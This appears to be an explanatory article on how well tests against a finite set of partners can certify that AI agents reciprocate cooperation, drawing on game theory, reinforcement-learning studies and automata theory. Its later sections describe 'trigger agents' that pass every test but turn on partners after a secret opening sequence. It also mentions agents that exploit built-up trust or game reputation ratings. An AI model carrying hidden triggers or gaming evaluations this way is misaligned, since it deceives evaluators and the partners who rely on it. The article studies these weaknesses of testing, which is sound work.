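# What tests against a finite set of partners can show about an agent's reciprocity

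## What does it mean to test an agent's reciprocity against a set of partners?

Reciprocity means cooperating with partners who cooperate, withdrawing cooperation from partners who do not, and resuming it when they cooperate again. In biology and economics, it is a standard explanation of how self-interested parties keep cooperating when nobody forces them to. AI researchers try to build agents that reciprocate. An agent is any program that chooses actions in an environment, from a small neural network in a simple video game to a large language model. To test an agent, researchers usually pair it with a limited set of co-players, called a partner suite, and record how it treats each one. The choices they make before the first game partly determine what they can conclude about how the agent would treat partners outside the suite.

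### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of these tests use the prisoner's dilemma or a close relative. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual numbers, the payoffs are as follows (the agent's first, the partner's second):

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

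In a single round, the agent earns more by defecting whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Yet two players who both defect get 1 each, while two who cooperate get 3 each. If the same two players meet repeatedly, a defection in one round can lead the partner to defect in the next, so cooperation may earn the agent more overall.

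The history of a game is the sequence of both players' moves so far. A strategy is a rule that assigns a move to every possible history, including histories that a given partner will never bring about. Four strategies come up often. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, ignore the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, then defects for the rest of the game.

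Over ten rounds, always defect scores 50 points against always cooperate, which scores 0. Against tit-for-tat it scores 14 to 9, because tit-for-tat cooperates only in the first round. Two tit-for-tat players score 30 each, and so do two grim triggers. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger respond differently to a partner who defects once, in round three, and otherwise cooperates. Tit-for-tat defects in round four and cooperates again from round five, while grim trigger defects from round four to the end.

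### Which strategies reciprocate?

Tit-for-tat became famous by winning two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, the second against a field of 63 entries. Axelrod attributed its success to four properties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner’s Dilemma* lists them: tit-for-tat is nice (never the first to defect), retaliatory, forgiving, and clear enough for others to predict. The entry adds that these ideas are too imprecise for us to say how large the class of strategies with all four properties is. This imprecision is a problem for a tester, who has to decide which agents belong to the class.

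Apart from clarity, the properties match the parts of reciprocity: the agent opens with cooperation, responds to defection, and forgives. Always cooperate opens with cooperation but does not respond to defection. Grim trigger does both but never forgives, so after a single defection it can never return to mutual cooperation, which earns 3 points a round. It is therefore not a reciprocator under the definition above, but it would pass a test that required only that an agent's cooperation depend on its partner's conduct.

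Win-stay-lose-shift is harder to classify. It repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 and changes it after earning 1 or 0, so it cooperates every second round against always defect. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) still counts it among the strategies that share all four of tit-for-tat's properties. Other researchers use a measure, described below, on which it shows no reciprocity. Neither classification is wrong, because the two rest on different definitions of reciprocity.

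### When cooperating takes many steps

In the table above, "cooperate" is a move. Agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, often act in a gridworld, a small two-dimensional map where they move around and collect things. A gridworld has no "cooperate" move. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, argued that cooperativeness in such worlds is a property of whole policies (an agent's rule for acting, the gridworld counterpart of a strategy) and that it comes in degrees.

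In their game Gathering, two players collect apples, and each can fire a beam that, after two hits, removes the other from the game for a while. Firing earns no reward directly, but removing the other player leaves more apples for the shooter. The researchers used the rate of beam use as their measure of aggression. In general, they set two thresholds on a measure like this. Policies below the lower threshold count as cooperating, policies above the upper one count as defecting, and those in between count as neither. *SocialJax* (2025), a more recent collection of such environments, still starts from separate sets of cooperating and defecting policies. The tester has to choose the measure and the thresholds, and changing them can change whether an agent counts as cooperating even if its behaviour stays the same.

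Researchers have tested reciprocity in several ways in a second gridworld, Coins, because the game is simple. Two players move on a five-by-five board where coins of two colours appear, one colour for each player. A player gains 1 point for picking up any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Eccles and colleagues tried two measures of how "nice" a player is. One was a hand-written count of recently stolen coins, with older thefts weighing less. The other was a neural network that estimated how much each action changed the other player's future rewards. The hand-written count gives the experimenter more control, but the network can be used without prior knowledge of the game.

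Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, defined cooperation in Coins as play that maximises the two players' total payoff. Their agent, a gridworld version of tit-for-tat, simulates how the game would continue to estimate what its partner gained by departing from cooperative play, and punishes once the total of those gains passes a threshold. They compared it with a version of grim trigger that treats any action other than the one its own cooperative policy predicts as a defection. Paired with a copy of itself, the tit-for-tat agent averaged 63 points a game and the grim agent 2, the same as a pure defector paired with its copy. Lerer and Peysakhovich attribute the grim agent's low score to its strict test for defection. That is plausible, but the grim agent also never resumes cooperating after a defection,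 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of how an agent recognises defection.

### The parts of a partner test

To run a partner test, the tester picks the partners, runs a number of games, computes a score, and decides what score is good enough. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) includes a typical example, in which a language model plays ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs in the table above, against each of four fixed policies, one of them tit-for-tat. The researchers run 30 independent simulations per condition and report the average payoff and the rate of cooperation. Small rules matter even in this simple design. If the software cannot read the model's answer after one retry, it enters a defection, so the record does not distinguish a formatting error from a defection the model chose.

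A scripted partner follows a rule that the tester wrote. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a small set of scripted partners: some that contribute a fixed amount every round, some that match the agent's last contribution, and "forgiving triggers" that punish a low contribution for one round and then return to their opening amount. Scripts are useful because the tester knows what the partner will do after any history.

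A partner may not behave as the name of its rule suggests. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a language model plays a game with five scripted players, without being told that they are scripted. Each player pays 0, 2 or 4 per round towards a common target, and if the group misses it, everyone risks losing what they kept. One of the four scripts copies the group's average. But once all five copying players have paid 2, each one averages the other four's payments with the model's and gets 1.6, 2 or 2.4. As the paper works out, the nearest permitted payment is always 2, so the copying players never change what they pay. The model therefore meets only three kinds of behaviour, although the suite lists four kinds of partner.

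A trained partner learns its behaviour, as the cooperating and defecting policies of Lerer and Peysakhovich did, and the tester has to observe it to find out what it does. A held-out partner is one that neither the agent nor its designers meet until the test, and it may be scripted or trained. Melting Pot, a test suite that Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) present in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, relies on held-out partners that are trained.

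Payoff is the simplest score, but it is a poor measure of reciprocity. Against a partner that always cooperates, an agent earns the most by defecting every round. Similarly, when the other players in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* always pay 4, the group reaches its target anyway, and the model does best by paying nothing. Payoff also depends on which other strategies the agent plays against. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry reports that when Axelrod's tournament was rerun two decades later, tit-for-tat came fourteenth out of fifty, though it reciprocated exactly as before and only the field had changed.

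Lerer and Peysakhovich combine payoffs in a more informative way. Their SelfMatch is what a strategy earns against its own copy. Safety is what it earns against a defector, minus what a defector would earn there. IncentC is what a partner earns by always cooperating with it, minus what the partner would earn by always defecting. Worked out for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the three scores are:

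| Strategy | SelfMatch | Safety | IncentC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | −10 | −20 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | −1 | 16 |
| Grim trigger | 30 | −1 | 16 |

The scores separate the two unconditional strategies from the conditional ones, as they should. But tit-for-tat and grim trigger score the same, because no partner in these pairings defects and then returns to cooperating. To test for forgiveness in this simple game, a tester has to add such a partner.

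The alternative is to score conditional cooperation directly. *SODE* (2026) subtracts an agent's rate of cooperation with extortionate partners, whose strategies aim at the larger share of the gains, from its rate with generous ones. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) works round by round instead. Write p(CD) for the chance that the agent cooperates after a round in which it cooperated and its partner defected, and likewise for the other three outcomes. Then:

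reciprocity = ½ [ p(CC) − p(CD) + p(DC) − p(DD) ]

persistence = ½ [ p(CC) + p(CD) − p(DC) − p(DD) ]

Reciprocity is the effect of the partner's last move on the agent's next move, and persistence is the effect of the agent's own last move. Tit-for-tat scores 1 on reciprocity, grim trigger scores ½, and the two unconditional strategies score 0. Win-stay-lose-shift also scores 0, which is the point of disagreement with Eccles and colleagues mentioned earlier.

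The same paper warns against using p(CD) − p(DC) as a measure of reciprocity, which it says is common in the literature. Subtracting the first formula from the second shows that this quantity is persistence minus reciprocity. Tit-for-tat, the textbook reciprocator, scores −1 on it. The mistake matters in practice because all five language models in the study depended more on their own last move than on their partner's.

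Someone has to set a threshold before any of these numbers can count as a pass. The formula cannot settle whether an agent with a reciprocity score of 0.6 is a reciprocator, and grim trigger, which never forgives, scores nearly as high at ½. Averages can also hide exploitation. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may cooperate for several rounds and then exploit the trust it has built up at the critical moment. An agent that defects only in the last of ten rounds still has a cooperation rate of 90%.

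### Three claims a pass might support

Suppose a language model has played 30 ten-round games against each of four partners: one that always cooperates, one that always defects, one that plays tit-for-tat, and one that defects once and then returns to cooperating. The tester's criterion covers all three parts of reciprocity, and the model meets it with every partner. The tester could then make at least three different claims.

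The suite claim is that the agent reciprocated with the partners in the suite. In these 120 games, it began by cooperating, retaliated against defection and forgave. The claim only describes what happened in those games, so it requires no assumption about other partners. Someone could still challenge it by finding a bug in the software or objecting to the criterion.

The population claim is that the agent reciprocates at a stated rate with partners from a stated distribution. For example, the agent will reciprocate at least 95 per cent of the time with an entry picked at random from next year's tournament. This is a prediction about partners the agent has mostly never met, and it means little without a specified population.

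The general claim is that the agent reciprocates with any partner it could meet, including one built later solely to exploit it. This claim attributes to the agent what philosophers call a disposition, a standing tendency that covers circumstances nobody has observed. People who want to rely on an agent among strangers would like to know that this claim is true. Lerer and Peysakhovich stated the obstacle when they explained why they tested their agents against copies of themselves: "we cannot enumerate all possible conditionally cooperative strategies".

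Researchers seldom dispute suite claims, but they do dispute whether a suite claim supports a population claim, and whether a population claim supports a general one. Testers usually hand-pick partners that are famous or easy to program, so a suite of four such partners is not a random sample of any population. Even a high rate across a population doesn't rule out a single partner that can exploit the agent in every game they play.

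## Which partners have researchers used to test learned reciprocity, and what did they conclude?

Since 2017, researchers have tested reciprocating agents against hand-coded strategies, selfish learners and copies of the agents themselves, but seldom against more than a few kinds of partner. Four studies that trained such agents show which partners researchers used and how far their conclusions went beyond what they tested.

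### A tit-for-tat agent and its four partners

Lerer and Peysakhovich took tit-for-tat as their standard. They listed four of its properties and counted an agent as solving a social dilemma if it had them too:

- It avoids exploitation by defectors and still gains from cooperating with cooperators.
- It earns cooperative payoffs with other conditional cooperators, such as its own copy.
- It corrects errors, because there is a way back to cooperation after an accidental defection.
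- It is simple to explain, and it gives its partner a reason to cooperate.

Before their agent plays with any partner, it learns two policies by playing against itself. In one training run, both copies receive the sum of the two players' points, which produces a cooperative policy. In the other, each copy receives only its own points, which in Coins produces a policy that grabs every coin.

The agent starts a game by playing the cooperative policy. To estimate what its partner gains by departing from that policy, the agent runs half of its simulations from the partner's actual move and half from the cooperative one, then adds the difference in the partner's average reward to a running total. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays the selfish policy for k turns, where k is large enough that the partner loses more than it had gained. Then it resets the total and cooperates again.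 A higher threshold makes the agent less likely to punish its partner because of estimation errors, but it also lets the partner gain more from defecting before the agent responds.

Unlike tit-for-tat, which resumes cooperating only after its partner does, this agent resumes after k turns whatever its partner did in the meantime. Lerer and Peysakhovich acknowledge that a pure defector could therefore exploit it repeatedly in an endless game.

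They tested the agent in a tournament of four strategies: the cooperative policy, the selfish policy, the tit-for-tat agent and their version of grim trigger. Each pair played 1,000 games. In Coins, the row player's average scores were:

| | Cooperator | Defector | Tit-for-tat agent | Grim agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 68 | −56 | 65 | −56 |
| **Defector** | 109 | 2 | 32 | 3 |
| **Tit-for-tat agent** | 69 | −14 | 63 | −14 |
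| **Grim agent** | 109 | 2 | 33 | 2 |

The defector and the cooperator test the first property. Against the defector, the tit-for-tat agent scores 16 points less than it would by defecting, while an unconditional cooperator scores 58 points less. The agent therefore limits exploitation but doesn't quite prevent it. It also does well with the cooperator.

The evidence on the second property is mixed. The agent earns 63 points with its copy but only −14 with the grim agent, the only other conditional cooperator in the tournament. The low score is due to the grim agent, which earns 109 points even with a partner that always cooperates, exactly as the defector does. The four named partners therefore show only three kinds of behaviour.

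The tournament has no partner that defects once and then cooperates again, so it tests error correction only indirectly, through the agent's score with its copy. Learned policies are noisy, and two such agents presumably misread each other now and then. The last property, an incentive for the partner to cooperate, shows in what a partner earns from the tit-for-tat agent, which is 65 by cooperating and 32 by defecting. The incentive is less clear in the study's second game, a version of Pong in which scoring earns 1 point and costs the other player 2. In the summary scores, the partner earns 2.5 points more by cooperating than by defecting, but in the full tournament table it earns −4 either way.

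Lerer and Peysakhovich also let a partner learn. They fixed one player's strategy in Coins and trained a new, selfish agent against it. The new agent learned to take every coin when paired with the pure cooperator or the pure defector, but learned to cooperate when paired with the tit-for-tat agent. This is a harder test than any single pairing in the tournament, because a learner tries many ways of playing before it settles on one. However, it tries only those that its learning algorithm leads it to. The researchers also could not repeat the test in Pong, where training was unstable.

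Their conclusions are of two kinds. One is a theorem about every possible partner: even an omniscient one does best by cooperating whenever the agent is in its cooperative phase. The proof assumes exact value estimates, no noise, and a game in which losing cooperation costs the partner more than it could gain from any single deviation. The trained agent has to work with approximations, so the theorem describes an idealised version of it. (A switching rule that outsiders can read is also a different sort of evidence from a test record.)

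Lerer and Peysakhovich's other conclusion, based on the tournament, is that the agent is a good strategy in a mixed environment of cooperators, tit-for-tat agents and defectors. This is close to a claim about a population, but it doesn't state the proportions, which affect how well the agent does against a defector's score. If the three kinds of partner are equally common, the scores above give the tit-for-tat agent an average of about 39 points in Coins and a pure defector about 48. If cooperators and defectors are equally common, the agent earns more than the defector only when tit-for-tat agents make up more than about 47% of the partners.

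### Learners trained side by side

Eccles and colleagues wanted agents to learn reciprocity during play, without first learning separate policies for cooperating and defecting. They trained two kinds of agent together. A selfish "innovator" learns only from the points it earns. An "imitator" also earns points, but receives a penalty that grows with the square of the difference between its own recent niceness and the innovator's. If the innovator steals coins, the imitator has a reason to steal too, so the innovator can learn that stealing doesn't earn it more points overall.

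In Coins, one imitator played with one innovator. The other two games, Cleanup and Harvest, each had four imitators and one innovator. In Cleanup, players earn points by collecting apples, but apples grow only if somebody clears waste from a river, which earns no points. In Harvest, apples regrow faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch that the players strip bare never recovers.

In all three games, groups with imitators earned more than groups of selfish learners. In Coins, however, the imitators did not match the near-perfect cooperation of Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent. Eccles and colleagues suggest that switching between two distinct policies gives a learning partner a clearer signal than matching its behaviour by degrees.

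Higher group earnings do not show that the imitators were responding to the innovator, so the researchers measured influence separately. They recorded games of Cleanup and trained another neural network to predict each player's next actions. This network keeps a list of numbers for every ordered pair of players, and the size of the list for the pair (A, B) indicates how much A's behaviour helps to predict B's. The averages were:

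| Imitators' measure of niceness | Innovator on imitator | Imitator on innovator | Imitator on imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Learned | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

The figure between two selfish learners was 0.27. The paper says the innovator's influence strongly exceeds this baseline, which is fair for 0.97 but not for 0.35. The measure also doesn't distinguish positive influence from negative. An agent that free-rides by stopping cleaning whenever the innovator starts would be just as predictable from the innovator's behaviour. The group's earnings and the fairly equal contributions to cleaning make free-riding unlikely here, but the influence score alone can't rule it out.

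A further experiment gives better evidence that the innovator cooperated because its partners were imitators. The researchers took an innovator that had learned to clean the river alongside four imitators, put several copies of it together, and let them keep learning. Contributions and earnings soon fell.

The partners in this study all came from the same training run as the agent they tested. Eccles and colleagues did not replace the trained innovator with a scripted defector. By the end of training the innovator had become much more cooperative, so the trained imitators had few occasions to retaliate, and we know little about how they would treat a partner that kept defecting. The researchers say that their algorithm "displays reciprocal behavior towards its co-players". Read literally, this is a suite claim, and the evidence supports it. They also call the algorithm "general", referring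 to the range of games it can learn, not the range of partners.

### Frozen partners with reputations

More recent work has returned to fixed partners. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) studies indirect reciprocity, in which an agent's treatment of one partner affects how others treat it later. In the paper's game, a donor chooses how much to give to a recipient, who usually gains ten times what the donor gives up. The recipient then rates the donor, and future partners can see the rating. The learning agent must learn both how much to give and how to rate others. It builds models of its partners from their public behaviour and uses them to calculate how changing its own conduct would eventually affect its rewards.

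The partners follow fixed scripts. Two come from the theory of reputation. Simple Standing gives a donor a bad rating only for refusing to help someone in good standing. Stern Judging also gives a bad rating for helping someone in bad standing. The researchers wrote others themselves. ProudCoop gives generously when its own reputation is high, HybridCoop gives more as its own and the recipient's reputations rise, and AllDefector never gives. The researchers used a sixth, simpler script for basic checks.

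The main test paired the agent with one HybridCoop and one AllDefector. The agent earned 2.225 points per interaction, 99% of the benchmark the researchers calculated for this pair. In all 20 training runs, it learned to vary its giving with the recipient's reputation and its ratings with the donor's conduct. Three standard learning methods reached between 69% and 80% of the benchmark, each by behaving the same way towards everyone.

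High scores did not always come from reciprocating. The same method, when trained with ProudCoop and AllDefector, produced an agent that gave to everyone, including defectors, and earned 104% of the benchmark. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with reputations, the agent averaged 3.62 points a round against two Stern Judging partners, compared with the 3 points from mutual cooperation. It did this by periodically defecting on partners in good standing and collecting the payoff of 5 before its own rating fell.

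Depending on the game and the partners, the same learning method therefore produced an agent that gave selectively, one that gave unconditionally, or one that cheated occasionally. All three scored well, but only the first looks like a reciprocator.

Lin and colleagues are careful to limit their conclusions. They ask whether a single agent can find its best response to a given population, and they train and score it with the same scripts. They list partners that learn as outside their scope and leave partners with richer memories of past play to future work. They vary the size of the population, up to 30 agents, but in the largest mixed population the agent's 29 partners still follow just two scripts. The larger populations therefore test whether the method scales, without adding new kinds of partner.

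### One learning algorithm in four games

Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, revive the idea of switching between two policies. Their agent cannot see its partner's rewards, so it estimates them as the reward it would expect for itself if the two swapped moves. It learns a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own expected reward, and a hostile one by subtracting it.

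The switching rule also needs only the agent's own rewards. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent adds up its partner's gains, whereas this one adds up its own losses compared with what it would expect from a cooperative partner. When the losses pass a threshold, it plays the hostile policy for a fixed number of steps and then cooperates again.

The only outside partner was a selfish agent that learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In three simple games, the researchers trained the two policies in advance, froze them, and let the PPO agent learn against the result. The games were the prisoner's dilemma, the Stag Hunt (where hunting together pays best but hunting alone is costly) and the Traveler's Dilemma (where both players do best by naming a high number, but each can gain by slightly undercutting the other). The two players' combined rewards at the end of training were:

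| Game | Two PPO agents | PPO and the frozen switching agent | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8.00 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 19.3 | 20 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the PPO agent learned to exploit an agent that never switches, earning 3.7 points a round while that agent earned 0.7. Willingness to cooperate therefore did not prevent exploitation, and the threat of retaliation very probably explains why the agent that does switch fared better.

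The results in the fourth game, a small two-player version of Cleanup, are less clear. The switching agent was still learning in this game, and players could also zap each other out of action for a few rounds. Combined rewards averaged 14 for two PPO agents, 16 with the switching agent and 18 with the agent that always cooperated. There were only five runs of each, and the results overlapped widely, so the order could be due to chance. The switching agent also attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, roughly twice as many as the always-cooperative agent. Morri and colleagues suggest that retaliation is less useful when the main difficulty is coordinating who does what.

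The near-perfect scores in the simple games come from the last five episodes of training. By then the PPO agent had learned to cooperate, so the scores reflect two cooperators playing together. We have to infer how the tested agent responded to defection from the PPO agent's decision to stop defecting. That is reasonable evidence that defection stopped benefiting the PPO agent, but it doesn't show how promptly the tested agent retaliated or how reliably it forgave.

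The paper's abstract says that the agent can induce cooperation in agents trained with "standard RL algorithms", but the experiments support this for only one, PPO. Morri and colleagues chose PPO because it earned the lowest combined rewards when playing with itself, which they took to mean that it would be the hardest partner to steer towards cooperation. It might instead be easy to steer, because an algorithm that quickly learns to defect when defection earns more reward may also quickly learn to cooperate when cooperation does.

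### Which partners recur?

| Study | Partners | What the researchers concluded |
|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | Cooperator, defector, own copy, grim agent; one selfish learner in Coins | A good strategy in a mixed environment; a theorem about all partners for an idealised agent |
| Eccles and colleagues | One selfish learner; other imitators in the five-player games | Suite claim |
| Lin and colleagues | Six scripts, one or two kinds at a time | Suite claim, with stated limits |
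| Morri and colleagues | Own copy; one selfish learner | Suite claim, worded to cover standard learning algorithms |

Three of the four studies tested the agent against selfish learners, and three tested it against agents of its own type. Two used unconditional defectors. Conditional cooperators that work differently from the tested agent are rarer. Lin and colleagues used several, while the only one in Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament behaved like a defector. None of the four studies used a held-out partner, because the designers knew every partner, or at least the algorithm that would train it, before the test.

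Researchers who test language models rely more on scripts, and they often reuse the same ones. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) uses tit-for-tat, always cooperate, always defect and a partner that moves at random, and cites earlier studies as precedent. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has a much larger suite of 13 scripts for cooperation games, but after the first round they follow only ten different rules. Tit-for-tat, "suspicious" tit-for-tat and "mirror" all copy the other player's last move, and differ at most in their opening move. Two other scripts both do the opposite of the other player's last move.

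Researchers in this field have long used small sets of test partners. *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025) criticises the evaluation of new strategies against small, unrepresentative sets of opponents, and argues that this biases conclusions about which strategies do better. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) instead train agents against a diverse distribution of co-players, so that the agents learn to adapt to a partner during the game. A tester could similarly draw partners from a stated distribution.

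Repeating a test with the same partners can't replace testing with more partners. Lerer and Peysakhovich's 1,000 games per pairing give precise averages for their four strategies, and Lin and colleagues' 20 training runs show that their method works reliably with HybridCoop and AllDefector. Neither result can be assumed to hold for a fifth strategy or a different script.

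## Why can agents with different strategies pass the same finite suite?

Tit-for-tat forgives and grim trigger never does, yet the two play identically against three of the most common scripted partners. Over six rounds, with C for cooperate and D for defect, the moves are:

| Partner | Partner's moves | Tit-for-tat's moves | Grim trigger's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
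| Always defect | D D D D D D | C D D D D D | C D D D D D |
| Tit-for-tat | C C C C C C | C C C C C C | C C C C C C |
| Defects once, in round three | C C D C C C | C C C D C C | C C C D D D |

The first three partners produce only two different histories, because the tit-for-tat partner has no defection to retaliate against here and so plays like the always-cooperate partner. Longer games would not help, since none of the three defects and then cooperates again.

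The fourth partner separates the strategies in round five. It would not separate them if it defected in round five and cooperated in round six, because the game would end before either agent could respond to its return to cooperation.

People tend to infer more from an ambiguous record than it shows. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, experimental subjects built models of strategies to fit records of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When several strategies fitted equally well, the subjects tended to infer one that punishes. Models that did not fit the record tended to be more complex than necessary and to include forgiveness. A tester who hopes to find a reciprocator could easily make the same mistake.

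### The argument for any finite suite

Adding the fourth partner solves the problem for tit-for-tat and grim trigger. But no finite list of partners solves it for every pair of strategies, as long as some possible history is missing from the record:

1. Each game produces one history, so a finite number of games produces a finite number of histories.
2. A strategy also assigns a move to every history that did not occur in the test.
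3. Take any reciprocator that passes. Keep its moves in all the tested games, and change what it does after some other history.
4. The altered strategy plays every game in the suite exactly as the original did, so it gets the same result on any score that the tester computes from those games.

This argument comes from the theory of finite state machines. Such a machine has a limited number of internal states, and each input produces an output and may change the machine's state. Many agents fit this description, with the partner's moves as inputs and their own moves as outputs. Tit-for-tat needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting, and the partner's last move determines which comes next.

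Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, proved that for any machine and any finite experiment on it, there are different machines that would have given the same results. His theorem also covers experiments on several copies of a machine, which are equivalent to restarting an agent for each partner.

*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) outlines the proof. The rule an experimenter infers from observations may be the machine's whole rule or only part of a larger machine's rule. Observations can therefore establish a minimum number of states for the machine, but not a maximum. Similarly, a tester who sees an agent retaliate knows that it doesn't always cooperate, but no number of games can show that the agent only retaliates and forgives.

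Engineers face the same problem when they check whether a device they cannot open matches its design. Lee and Yannakakis point out in *Conformance Testing* that for any test sequence, it is easy to construct a machine that passes without matching the design. In *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, Vaandrager and Melse (2024) give a simple example of a faulty machine that follows the design for N inputs, the length of the longest test, and then does something else. An agent that reciprocates for 20 rounds and then always defects would likewise pass any suite of 20-round games.

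### How many histories does a suite leave out?

An agent that passes can also depart from reciprocity in games no longer than those tested. In a 20-round game with two possible moves per round, a partner can play 1,048,576 different sequences. If the agent and its partner are both deterministic, meaning that each always makes the same move after the same history, every game between them is identical. With a suite of 50 such partners, the agent therefore faces at most 50 sequences, about one in 21,000, however often the tester repeats the games.

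Partners that move at random can produce a new sequence in every game, but even 50,000 games would cover less than 5% of the possible sequences. In longer games, the share covered is much smaller. *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) describes a tournament of 30 strategies playing 100-round games, where a partner has about 10³⁰ possible sequences in each game.

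In a short game of known length, a tester could try every sequence of partner moves. With two possible moves per round, 524,288 games would reveal everything a deterministic agent does over 20 rounds, since only the partner's first 19 moves can affect it. A simple program can play that many games. But each extra round doubles the number, and 40 rounds would take about 550 billion games. In a gridworld where a partner can move in four directions, 20 steps already allow about a trillion sequences.

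Many different strategies can fit the same test record. A deterministic agent's own earlier moves follow from its strategy, so only its partner's moves can put it in a different situation. Over 20 rounds there are 1,048,575 such situations: one in the first round, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. Fifty deterministic partners put the agent in fewer than 1,000 of them. In each of the others it could cooperate or defect, so more than 2^1,047,000 strategies fit the record.

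Some gaps in a suite are easy to close by adding a partner. Tit-for-tat and grim trigger play differently against all but 40 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences of partner moves. In those 40, once the partner has defected, it does not cooperate again before the last round. Always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat produce only sequences of this kind. A partner that chose each move by coin toss would almost certainly have separated the two strategies in a single game.

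### The trigger agent

It is much harder to detect an agent that departs from reciprocity in only a few games. A trigger agent reciprocates except after one particular sequence of partner moves. For example, it might play tit-for-tat unless its partner opens with C, D, D, C, D, C, in which case it defects for the rest of the game. (Grim trigger, despite its name, is a different strategy, since any defection sets it off.)

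Suppose a partner opens with those six moves and then always cooperates. From round seven, the trigger agent earns 5 points a round and its partner earns nothing. With every partner that opens differently, the trigger agent has the same payoffs, cooperation rate and reciprocity score as tit-for-tat.

Anyone who knows the suite can build a trigger agent that passes it. There are 64 possible openings of six moves, and 50 deterministic partners use at most 50 of them, so at least 14 can serve as triggers. A larger suite requires a longer trigger, but ten moves are enough for 1,000 partners and twenty are enough for a million.

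The agent doesn't have to be complicated either. As a finite state machine, the example above needs nine states: six to keep track of the opening, one for permanent defection and two for ordinary tit-for-tat. A tester who knew that the agent had fewer than nine states could rule out this strategy, but the test record doesn't show how many states the agent has.

### Do strategies like this exist?

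Handshake, a strategy in the Axelrod library of programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperates on its first move and defects on its second. From then on, it always cooperates if its partner made the same two opening moves, and always defects otherwise.

This is roughly the reverse of a trigger agent, because Handshake defects by default and the special opening makes it cooperate. A suite can miss the change just as easily. Against always cooperate, always defect and tit-for-tat, Handshake cooperates in the first round and defects in every later round. A strategy that did this with everyone would have the same record. But a partner that opened with C, D and then defected for 18 rounds would earn 94 points to Handshake's 4, because Handshake's moves don't depend on anything its partner does after the opening.

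The library credits the idea to Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), which describes a population that has settled on one stable way of playing when another would earn its members more. A mutant with a signal that doesn't lower its payoff can play the better way with others that give the signal and keep playing the old way with everyone else.

Handshakes can also emerge without anyone designing them. In *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2017) used an evolutionary algorithm to train three finite state machines. They scored each machine by how often it took over a population that started as half its own copies and half copies of another strategy. Two of the three machines developed a handshake.

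One of these machines opens with C, C, D and cooperates if its partner opens the same way. Of the 164 strategies in the study, only one other established cooperation with this machine, and it took about 20 rounds. A tester with a much larger suite than usual could therefore still miss that the machine can establish cooperation.

The training favoured handshakes in these machines, since a strategy that cooperates with its own copies and defects against others can spread. Training an agent to reciprocate does not so obviously favour a trigger. The experiment shows that optimisation can produce this kind of behaviour when it is rewarded, but gives little evidence about how often it would appear otherwise.

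A suite may also set off a short trigger by accident. Kejriwal and colleagues' tournament includes both Handshake and Alternator, which alternately cooperates and defects, starting with cooperation. Alternator's first two moves therefore match Handshake's, and Handshake cooperates with it from then on.

### Does the tester need to identify the strategy?

A tester might object that a certificate of reciprocity only needs to show that an agent's strategy is reciprocal, not which strategy it is. For example, tit-for-tat defects once after each of its partner's defections, while "two tits for tat" defects twice. Both strategies are reciprocal, so a certificate could cover both, and a suite that failed to separate them would do no harm.

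The objection holds for such pairs but not for tit-for-tat and a trigger agent, because only the first is a reciprocator. If their records are identical, any rule based only on the record must give them the same verdict. It must either certify an agent that can turn permanently against a cooperative partner or fail to certify tit-for-tat.

In *Black Box Checking*, Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis (1999) study this weaker question of how a tester can find out whether an unknown machine has a particular property, without comparing it to a complete design. Their worst case is a "combination lock", a machine whose n states form a line. In each state, one correct input leads to the next state and any other input leads back to the start. The fault is in the last state, which the tester can reach only by giving n − 1 correct inputs in a row.

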